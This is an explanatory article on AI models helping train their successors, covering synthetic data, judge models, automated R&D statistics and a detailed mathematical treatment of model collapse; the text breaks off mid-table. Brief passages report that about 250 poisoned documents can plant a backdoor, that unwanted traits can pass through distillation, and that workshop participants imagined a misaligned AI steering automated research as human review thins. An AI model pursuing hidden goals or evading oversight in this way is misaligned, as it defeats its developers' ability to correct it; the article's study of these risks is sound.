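# Risks of AI systems training their successors on data they generate

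## How do AI systems already help to make their successors?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. For most of the field's history, people did all the work of building such systems. They wrote the text that a model learned from, marked its answers, wrote its training code and decided which experiments to run. Developers now give a growing part of this work to their existing models, so the output of one model helps to train the next. Each round of this loop is called a generation. Supporters expect the loop to speed up progress, while critics expect it to pass mistakes, and perhaps sabotage, from one generation to the next, with fewer and fewer people able to notice.

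### How developers build a language model

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. Developers gather a huge corpus, much of it from the web, and clean it. The model starts out as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The explainer *Understanding AI* gives the example of Llama, an open model with versions of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next word, and compares the result with the word that actually follows. If the network gave that word the probability p, its penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and very large when p is close to 0. The program shifts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process through the rest of the corpus. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true or whether a person wrote it.

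A pretrained model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question with a list of further questions. Post-training is the set of later stages that make the model useful. In fine-tuning, developers continue the same word-prediction training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a verifier scores them, and the training program makes the patterns in high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier can be a person, a test suite that runs the model's code, or another model. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits one variety, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with several recent gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer.

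Earlier models now supply both example text for fine-tuning their successors and scores for reinforcement learning. Either can influence the new model badly, because fine-tuning teaches it to imitate whatever the examples contain, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards whatever the verifier rewards, including answers rewarded by mistake.

### Where an earlier model's output gets in

The open web is the only channel through which models' output reaches their successors without a developer choosing to use it. People publish text that models wrote, crawlers collect it, and it enters the next pretraining corpus. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Self-improvement or self-deception?* (2026), the corporate and legislative strategist Jacqueline Cartier describes the internet as fast filling up with such material. Cartier gives no figure for the share, though the best-known danger, model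 collapse, depends heavily on it. Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and then of accuracy, when developers train models repeatedly on earlier models' output. A developer usually cannot tell which model wrote a web page, or on what instructions.

Developers also deliberately train models on material written by other models. Synthetic data is training data produced by a model rather than written by people or measured from the world, such as practice problems, worked solutions and imaginary conversations. It can also include training environments for reinforcement learning, which are simulated tasks with a way of scoring attempts at them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop of company researchers and outside experts held in July 2025. One participant from a frontier AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand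 new environments for future models, far more than one person could have built by hand. It is also more than one person could easily inspect, and a faulty scoring rule in an environment would reward the wrong behaviour every time a model trained there.

Distillation is a more deliberate kind of copying. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires the teacher's abilities. The student is often smaller and cheaper to run. It is unclear how much else it acquires from the teacher, but Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, mentions research in which some unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data.

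Developers also use language models, called judge models, to evaluate other models' outputs, which used to require a person. According to Toner and colleagues, developers use judge models "at massive scale" to filter training data, carry out safety training and grade solutions to problems. The judge's evaluations determine which documents stay in the corpus and which answers earn a reward, so a judge with a blind spot can shape a successor without contributing any text that an auditor could find.

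Writing code and running experiments is the least direct way AI systems help to make their successors, and the one that has grown most visibly. Models write the programs that clean data, run training and measure results. An unnoticed bug in a data filter changes what the next model learns, and a bug in an evaluation changes which version developers keep. Anthropic uses its Claude models both to write code and to automatically review each proposed change before it can enter the codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer would have helped, but about two-thirds would still have got through.

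### How far it has gone

Those review figures come from *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which Anthropic published in June 2026. Its most quoted figure is that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

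The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the attribution method has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no person typed either. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. But the figure overstates how much of the work AI does, because it measures only the quantity of code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic itself says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A line count also doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic has a financial interest in the claim as well. Fortune (2026) noted that the post appeared as the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares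 to the public.

The same post reports two results on experiments. In one test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples depend on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison between models means more than the absolute number. In the other test, Claude agents worked on the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people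 had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure AI's involvement in all of its research and development, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a tree of task types. Claude investigated how people carried out each task, and a separate Claude model rated the tasks on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, but none was fully autonomous. Because Claude models investigated and rated the tasks, these figures depend on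 the sort of AI judgement that critics distrust.

OpenAI appears to be in a similar position. The company says its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Scribner reports that an OpenAI employee has also described the training of new experimental models there as largely automated, with AI systems running experiments that people direct.

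Outsiders have seen little of the underlying evidence. The evaluation nonprofit METR had unusual access for *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to Salvaggio's summary, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. It seems safe to say that models do most of the coding and a good part of the experimental work at one leading developer, but more precise claims depend largely on what the companies themselves report.

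### What people still decide

The *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how AI agents and people currently divide the work. AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI calls this growing delegation "AI R&D automation". It reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors without human intervention.

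Toner and colleagues distinguish the research engineer, who implements experiments, fixes bugs and builds datasets, from the research scientist, who forms hypotheses, interprets surprises and allocates computing power. AI does much more of the engineer's job than the scientist's. One of Anthropic's tests suggests how well models can do part of the scientist's job. The company picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a Claude judge compared the researcher's next step with a model's suggestion. The judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher's choice had been strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

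When development is only partly automated, a person can still reject a bad result, but only if they see it, and that is becoming less certain. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Its monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further checks each week, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to automate further, until people mostly read reports of experiments that AI systems have run. It may also be hard to tell from the inside when routine development has become recursive self-improvement, a problem that Jackson discusses in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but warns that the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour their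 developers did not intend) could compound as models build their successors.

Errors do not have to wait for full automation, though. Every channel above is open now, with people still choosing the goals.

### The critics' argument

The case against the loop usually arrives as a single worry. It contains three claims.

1. Errors amplify. One model's mistakes enter the data, scores and code behind the next model, which builds on them and adds its own, so that faults grow with each generation.
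2. A little poison spreads. Someone who plants a small number of harmful examples can change how a model behaves, and that model's output then carries the change to its successors.
3. Fallible models cannot vouch for each other. Language models hallucinate, which means that they produce fluent, confident statements that are false or unsupported, and a checker with the same weakness will let such statements through.

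Cartier's Washington Examiner piece states the claims about errors and checkers clearly for a general audience. Its central term is "architectural hallucination", which refers to guesses that harden into assumptions once AI systems learn from, validate and build on one another. The piece cites research on model collapse but offers little other evidence, and it moves quickly from web text to code to agents as though the same mechanism governed all three. Salvaggio gives a more mechanical account, comparing a closed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. Salvaggio argues that today's AI agents are many copies of the same training, so without varied input they converge and repeat themselves, and concludes that self-improvement will probably disappoint. Piper fears nearly the opposite, that the automation will work and people will lose control of it.

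Cartier does not discuss poisoning. The closest discussion in the policy literature is in Toner and colleagues, who report that several workshop participants speculated that misaligned goals might emerge by accident or malicious actors might cultivate them, and that with less human oversight an AI system could turn automated research towards those goals. The experimental support comes from security research, including a demonstration that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present.

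Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. To find out whether errors amplify, researchers have to measure error rates over several generations of models, using the mixture of human data, filtering and checking that developers really use. A single bad output proves very little. Average quality is almost useless as a test for poison, because a model with a backdoor can score normally on every ordinary benchmark, so researchers have to plant the fault themselves and then look for it in the student model. For models used as checkers, researchers need to measure how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose two models each wrongly approve one false answer in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both approve the same false answer one time in a hundred, but if they make the same mistakes, this happens one time in ten and the second check adds nothing.

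## Why can a model trained on earlier models' output get worse?

The critics' claim that errors amplify rests mainly on research into model collapse. The best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024), divides the process into two phases. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of its data. In late collapse, its output varies far less than the original data and hardly resembles them. Collapse can happen without an attacker, which is one reason *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) treats it as a separate problem from data poisoning.

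### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues regard finite samples as the main cause. A model assigns some probability to every possible text, but its successor learns only from the texts the model happens to produce. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times and gets 53 heads, a student who sees only the tosses will conclude that the coin favours heads. Larger samples shrink this error, and an infinite sample would remove it.

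Limits on what a model can represent cause a different kind of error, which more data cannot fix. Suppose the data form two well-separated humps and the model can only represent a single bell curve. The best-fitting curve peaks between the humps, where there are hardly any data. If sampling and training were perfect, later models of the same kind would add no further error, because each could copy the first model's curve exactly.

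The remaining source of error is imperfect training. Even with unlimited data and a large enough network, the training program may reach a poor solution because its search method favours some solutions over others or because the penalty it minimises isn't quite the right one.

A new model inherits all of these errors because it is trained to match the previous model's output. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a random walk, an idea taken from Xu and colleagues. Each generation starts from the last one's estimate and takes a random step away from it, with a typical size proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training samples. A later step may cancel an earlier one by chance, but nothing pulls the estimates back towards the truth, because only the first generation was trained on the original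 data. If the fitting method is also biased, it pushes every step in the same direction.

A more powerful model doesn't necessarily help. Shumailov and colleagues point out that extra capacity can either counteract the noise in a sample or reproduce it more faithfully.

### The simplest case, worked through

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is fully defined by its mean μ, which fixes its centre, and its variance σ², which measures its spread. We can draw n samples from a normal distribution with variance σ₀² and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. We then discard the samples, draw n new ones from the fitted distribution, and repeat.

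The maximum-likelihood mean is the average of the samples. The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the samples from that average. It comes out slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the curve that produced them. The next round multiplies by the same factor again, so after t generations

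expected variance = σ₀² × (1 − 1/n)^t.

The mean wanders in the meantime. The average of n samples from a curve with variance σ² misses that curve's mean by a random amount with variance σ²/n. The misses in different rounds are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up:

expected squared drift = (σ₀²/n) × [1 + (1 − 1/n) + … + (1 − 1/n)^(t−1)] = σ₀² × [1 − (1 − 1/n)^t].

The two expressions sum to σ₀², so on average all the variance that the curve loses reappears as error in its position.

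| Generations | Variance left, n = 100 | Squared drift of the mean, n = 100 | Variance left, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 99.0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 95.1% |

All the percentages are expected shares of the original variance. After 100 generations with n = 100, the curve is much narrower and its centre has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The final model would describe a narrow range of cases very precisely, but that range would probably be the wrong one.

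These averages make the process look better than it typically is, because a few runs with a large variance pull them up. With n = 100, the median run has only about 13% of its variance left after 100 generations. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance corrects the bias but doesn't prevent collapse. The expected variance then stays at σ₀², but each run's variance still shrinks towards zero because the errors multiply. For example, a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the starting value. The theorem in the Nature paper shows that, with this correction, the variance converges to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without bound.

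The speed of collapse depends on the sample size, n. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the probability that the standard deviation still exceeds a small value ε after k generations is at most (σ₀/ε) × exp(−k/(4n − 1)), so the number of generations needed for collapse grows roughly in proportion to n. They conclude that collapse could be very slow in practice if real training is close to this ideal kind of fitting. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, contains a proof that no estimator, meaning no formula for the estimates, can fundamentally improve on the rate of loss in the closed loop.

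### Why rare cases vanish first

Rare words can disappear when a model is trained on an earlier model's output. Suppose a model writes a corpus of M words and gives a certain word probability q each time. The chance that the word never appears is (1 − q)^M, or about e^(−qM). A word expected ten times has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being absent, while a word expected once has a 37% chance. If the next model sets its probabilities by counting words in that corpus, a missing word gets probability zero and can never return. A common word's frequency can fall in one generation and recover in the next, because it is unlikely to reach zero.

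Suresh and colleagues showed that, under this rule, a word that occurs λ times in the original corpus survives k generations with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). Over ten generations, this lower bound is about 10% for a word seen once, 63% for a word seen ten times, and more than 99.99% for a word seen a hundred times. If the loop ran forever, a single word would eventually fill the whole corpus.

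Unlike a word counter, a neural network almost never assigns a probability of exactly zero, and it can sometimes reconstruct a rare word from related material, so a word that disappears from the training data is less likely to be lost for good. But developers often make rare words less likely to appear by not sampling from the model's full distribution. They may lower the temperature setting, which makes probable words even more probable, or let the model choose only among the few most likely words. Xie and Hu note that these settings remove rare content from the generated corpus before the next model trains on it. Because this loss comes from a deliberate choice of settings, a larger sample won't undo it.

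### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which was tiny even then. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens (words or fragments of words). For each block, the fine-tuned model wrote the next 64 tokens. These continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, and the next generation trained on it. The researchers continued this for about ten generations and repeated the whole process five times with different random seeds.

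They measured the damage in perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p penalty on text from the test set. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's mean perplexity from 115 to 34. For the runs that kept no original data, the paper reports a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The starting figure of 20 doesn't match the 34, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so only the direction and rough size of the change are safe to use. In a second set of runs, each generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data, and the degradation was minor. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) later analyzed the published curves using its own measure and found that the shift was 3.8 times larger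 without the original data.

The published sample outputs are more dramatic than these figures. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the model trained on real articles continued with Revival architecture, though it misdated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. Generation 1 mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 produced a list of languages, and generation 9 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Because the model trained on real articles already made factual errors, the samples are clearer evidence that later models drift off the subject than that they lose knowledge.

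The researchers also used the first model to score text from later ones. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as expected from the theory. They also produced a growing tail of text that the first model would almost never have produced, so later models were adding new errors as well as losing rare content. Repetition alone did not explain the decline. When the researchers penalised repeated phrases, the models produced less suitable continuations, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

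The experiment's set-up makes the result hard to generalize to other systems. The models generated text by beam search, keeping only the five most probable partial continuations at each step and discarding less likely wording. That probably sped up the loss of rare content. But the models wrote their continuations in response to real passages, and every generation started afresh from a model with ordinary pretraining, both of which would have slowed the decline.

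### What newer experiments add

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, reran the OPT-125m experiment without the prompts from real articles and with ordinary random sampling instead of beam search. Over ten generations trained only on generated text, perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102, and the training corpus kept 59% of its rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent).

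Le also trained a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on 30,000 tokens from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. It lost four in five of its rare words in 12 generations. A formula that accounts only for chance in sampling predicted the loss to within three percentage points at every generation, so finite samples explain nearly all of it. The same formula predicted that OPT-125m would keep only 33% of its rare words. It kept 59%, most likely because every generation restarted from the same pretrained model, whose parameters still held the missing vocabulary.

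Restarting every generation from the same base model doesn't prevent decline altogether. With this setup, *SIGMA* (2026) found that generated texts became mildly but steadily less spread out in a numerical map of meaning over 50 generations.

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, September 2026) casts doubt on some of the fastest collapses in the literature. It examined vLLM, a program that many researchers use to generate text from language models. Such programs choose words using random numbers computed from a starting value called a seed. When a researcher gives vLLM one seed for a whole batch of requests, every request receives the same random numbers, so vLLM tends to choose the same words at the same positions in unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on those texts makes those words more probable. If the researcher reuses the seed for the next generation, vLLM becomes even more likely to choose them.

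When the same random seed was reused, the share of distinct four-word sequences written by one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When the seed changed each generation, the share was still 0.95. Seven models from five families lost diversity quickly when the seed was reused but kept it when each request had its own seed. Liu and Han also found signs of seed reuse in the data released with a peer-reviewed collapse study of a much larger model, Gemma-2-27B. Seed reuse is unlikely to explain the Nature result, because that study generated its data with beam search, which normally involves no random draws.

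Some decline remained after Liu and Han removed the fault. Of the eight models they tested, five drifted slowly, in line with the theory, and three became incoherent within three generations. The incoherent models still scored well on the count of distinct sequences, because incoherent text can be highly varied. Results like this make it hard to compare studies that use different measures. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the evidence on whether collapse occurs, and how severely, as fragmented partly for this reason.

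### Facts can fail before fluency does

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for a stage at which a model still writes fluently but gets facts wrong. Such a model is more dangerous than one that writes gibberish, which is easy to reject. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on blocks of Wikipedia text of which 25%, 50% or 100% was synthetic. After each generation, they asked it 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography and world religions.

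In one study, models trained on earlier models' output got worse in three stages. At first, they answered about as well as before. Then their accuracy fell while their answers remained well formed and confident. Finally, they stopped following instructions, and their accuracy approached the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With fully synthetic data, the second stage began within the first few generations and the third followed. With 50% synthetic data, the second stage began around the middle of the run, and with 25% it began only late in the run.

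One question was about what two groups in ancient India had both opposed. In the half-synthetic run, the model correctly answered Brahminic orthodoxy in generations 1, 2 and 4, but by generation 11 it chose a wrong answer with a probability of 0.98. By then, the model in the fully synthetic run was producing gibberish. The unmodified model had also got this question wrong, so the example illustrates the pattern but is weak evidence for it.

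Two of the usual warning signs also failed, and a developer who relied on either could have missed the decline. For several generations in the middle of the fully synthetic run, the model's perplexity on its own text stayed stable while its perplexity on real text kept rising. Late in the same run, scores on an automatic check of whether answers agreed with the reference answers began to improve, because long, nonsensical answers happened to share words with the reference answers.

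The experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from the text being synthetic. It covered one small model and had no comparison run on human text alone. Repeated fine-tuning can damage a model's knowledge even when people wrote the text. One of the experiment's results suggests that subject matter has a large effect. When the researchers fine-tuned on text about world religions and tested on the same subject, accuracy fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 for general Wikipedia text.

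Le's study includes a cleaner test of facts. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m on generated sentences about where they lived. Some people appeared hundreds of times in each corpus, and others about once. In one chain of models, 30% of each generation's training sentences came fresh from the true list, and the previous model wrote the rest. Models in the later generations named the right city for 19% of people, compared with 55% in a chain trained only on fresh sentences. Accuracy on the 200 most frequently mentioned people barely declined over the ten generations, so the losses were among people mentioned less often, as the word-counting argument predicts.

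Results depend heavily on which model each generation starts from. In the chain with 19% accuracy, every generation restarted from the original pretrained model. When each generation continued from its predecessor's parameters, with the same 30% of fresh sentences, accuracy rose to 65% because the model added new facts to the ones it already had. But on real scientific abstracts, continuing from the predecessor was worse than restarting, and the damage was still growing when the experiment ended.

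Le then let some of the invented people move to another city between generations, so even a perfect copy of an old fact could be false. When each person had a 40% chance of moving per generation, the chain that inherited its parameters named a former city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for the restarting chain and at most 3% for the chain with only fresh sentences.

Evidence of harm from a single round of contamination is weaker. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) also describes fluency as the last quality to deteriorate, but bases this on earlier work. Its own small fine-tuning test found no loss of accuracy from contaminated data. The test didn't repeat the training loop, so it doesn't contradict the experiments above, but it suggests that some synthetic text in a corpus doesn't always do measurable harm.

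### What the strongest results assume

The most important assumption is that each generation's data replace all earlier data. Shumailov and colleagues describe a more general process in which the next dataset mixes a share α of the new model's output, a share β of the data behind the previous generation, and a share γ of the original data, but their theorems set β and γ to zero. (The Nature article first printed the wrong pair of symbols here, which *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed.) *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) likewise proves that collapse is unavoidable when models train on synthetic data alone. These proofs don't apply if human data stay in the mix.

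Another assumption is that the sample size stays fixed. In the bell-curve example, round t adds a squared error of about σ²/n to the position of the mean. If n grows fast enough from round to round, the sum of these errors stays finite however long the process runs. Han and colleagues, again citing Xu, state that for unbiased fitting, n must grow faster than in proportion to t. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, similarly proves that, for bell curves, collapse is almost certain unless the data grow fast enough or the developer keeps the old data.

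According to *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026), most research has considered models that train on their own output, whereas the web mixes text from many models. The basic theory also assumes that every output goes into the next training set, but developers usually filter synthetic data and often keep only answers that a verifier has approved.

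How closely real training matches the replacement case depends on the kind of data. Web text mostly accumulates, because new pages written by models join old pages written by people, and developers can keep their earlier crawls. Post-training data can come much closer to replacement, which is the dangerous case. If a developer discards last year's examples and has the newest model write a complete new set, they have replaced the data in the way the theorems require, even if the pretraining corpus is still mostly human writing.

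## Does keeping human data in the mix stop the decline?

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when new data are added to the old instead of replacing them, which is closer to how pretraining works. Training sets have also kept growing. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

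### Replacing data and accumulating it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. The next model was trained from scratch on either the new collection alone or all the collections so far, including the original. When models learned only from the newest collection, error on held-out stories rose over the generations at every model size and sampling temperature the researchers tried. By the eighth generation, one of these models was producing words such as "possibilitant". When models learned from all the collections, error stayed level or fell.

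Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone might explain the result. To check, the researchers grew the training set at the same rate but filled it entirely with synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original data mattered as well as the volume. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, a dataset called TinyStories, so the experiment tests the value of keeping the first generation's data rather than human writing in particular.

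Results were more mixed for other kinds of model. The performance of a diffusion model (one that generates data by gradually removing noise) trained on the shapes of drug molecules held steady over eight rounds of accumulation. An image model trained on photographs of faces slowly got worse even with accumulation, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

Linear regression shows why the original data help so much. Suppose each label is a weighted sum of d input numbers, plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real examples, with expected squared error E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1). It then labels the same T inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and its successor learns from those labels.

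If the new labels replace the old ones, every generation adds another E₁, so the error after n generations is n × E₁. If the labels accumulate, the fit to all the earlier data is ŵₙ₋₁, and the new batch of labels scatters around that same fit. On its own, the new batch would give the estimate ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ, where eₙ is the chance error of one batch. But it is only one of n equal batches, so the pooled estimate is

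ŵₙ = [(n − 1)ŵₙ₋₁ + (ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ)] / n = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

Squaring turns the factor 1/n into 1/n². The chance errors of different batches are independent, so their squares simply add up:

error after n generations = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E₁ × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 × E₁.

The table gives the error in multiples of E₁. The third column is the control case, in which the training set grows but contains only the latest model's output. The values in the last column are approximations that hold when T is much larger than d.

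| Generations | Replacement | Growing but all synthetic | Accumulation | Same amount of data, all real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

The bound holds even though the original data shrink to 10% of the total after ten generations and 1% after a hundred. In this setting, a developer has to keep the original data to prevent a runaway decline, but doesn't have to maintain their share. The last column shows that adding 99 synthetic batches to one real batch raised the error by 63%, whereas a hundred real batches would have cut it to about a hundredth.

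### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, applied a tougher standard, which is whether a developer who adds more data still gets a better model. They also used linear regression, but held the synthetic share of the data fixed while the total grew. The synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong rule. If n is the number of examples, p the synthetic share and c² the average squared gap between the answers of the wrong rule and the true one, then for large n

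error on real data ≈ σ²d/n + p²c².

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n, so it sets a floor that extra data can't lower unless the synthetic share falls towards zero. Giving synthetic examples less weight in training doesn't remove the floor either, because some of it remains at any fixed weight above zero.

People often cite this work for its claim that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, but its formula shows that the effect can be small. With σ² and c² both equal to 1, the floor is 0.0001 for a 1% synthetic share, 0.01 for 10% and 0.25 for 50%. A model with 100 inputs would need a million examples before the 1% floor made up half of its error. A better teacher has a smaller c², which lowers the floor. The paper also uses "synthetic" unusually broadly, for any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, so human writing that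 matched the task badly would create the same kind of floor.

The researchers then tested the idea on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, again with machine-written children's stories. Even moderate shares of synthetic text slowed the improvement that normally comes from more data. They expected the improvement to level off eventually, based only on the theory. When they trained only on synthetic text, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion, so using a larger model doesn't reliably protect against the effects of synthetic data.

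Evidence from larger-scale pretraining is more favourable for a single round of training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that mixing natural text with model-written paraphrases of web pages did no harm. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often did harm, especially when the training set was small, and sometimes even when most of the mixture was natural text. This may be because a paraphrase keeps the content of a human page, while a model writing from scratch has to supply the content itself. The study doesn't test what happens when a later model trains on text written by the models trained on these mixtures.

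### What counts as collapse

The two regression results hardly conflict. In both, error levels off above zero, and more synthetic data won't reduce it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say this avoids collapse, which they define as error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues call it collapse because adding data no longer helps.

This kind of disagreement is common in the literature. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers on model collapse and finds eight definitions. Three define collapse by error on real data, as a catastrophic rise, any rise, or a rise that never ends. Four define it by what the model produces, as less variety, missing rare cases, blurred categories, or content with no counterpart in the real data. The eighth defines it as a change in how quickly performance improves with more data.

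One example is an image generator whose standard quality score got twice as bad by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Whether the OPT-125m experiment in the Nature paper shows collapse also depends on the definition. In the version that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. This doesn't meet a definition that requires unlimited growth, but later models produced improbable text, which meets a different definition.

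Schaeffer and colleagues expect models pretrained on growing mixtures of real and synthetic data to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much or how fast. They don't expect error to rise catastrophically or endlessly. As part of their case, they calculate from the word-counting model that, with a web-scale corpus, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse, though rare items would vanish much sooner.

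Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, so the forecast comes from one side of the dispute. The forecast also leaves out post-training, where replacement is more likely. Xie and Hu remain more pessimistic, writing in their August 2026 review that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery afterwards is nearly impossible.

A developer with a limited computing budget may also be unable to train on all the accumulated data. If each model trains on a fixed-size sample of that data as it grows, each sample contains less of the original data than the one before. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, error seemed to level off in such experiments, but as of early 2025 nobody had proved that it must. *Collapse or Thrive* compared three ways of using the data, testing them on bell curves, on another simple statistical model and in language-model fine-tuning.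 It also found that collapse can be contained.

### How much fresh data is enough?

Developers can also add new human data in every generation, which should help more than only keeping the old data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) presents a theoretical study of a loop in which a share α of each training set is fresh real data and the previous model generates the rest. The training set doesn't label which examples are real.

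Each generation makes a new error, and the fresh data dilute the errors it inherits. Khelifa and colleagues proved that, when the errors are small, an error made m generations ago has weight (1 − α)^(2m). If every generation adds an error of the same size, the weights sum to 1/[1 − (1 − α)²] in the long run. The table compares these values with their results from training a model for 20 generations on clusters of points in ten dimensions.

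| Fresh share α | Weight of an error from five generations ago | Long-run total, in units of one generation's error | Result after 20 generations |
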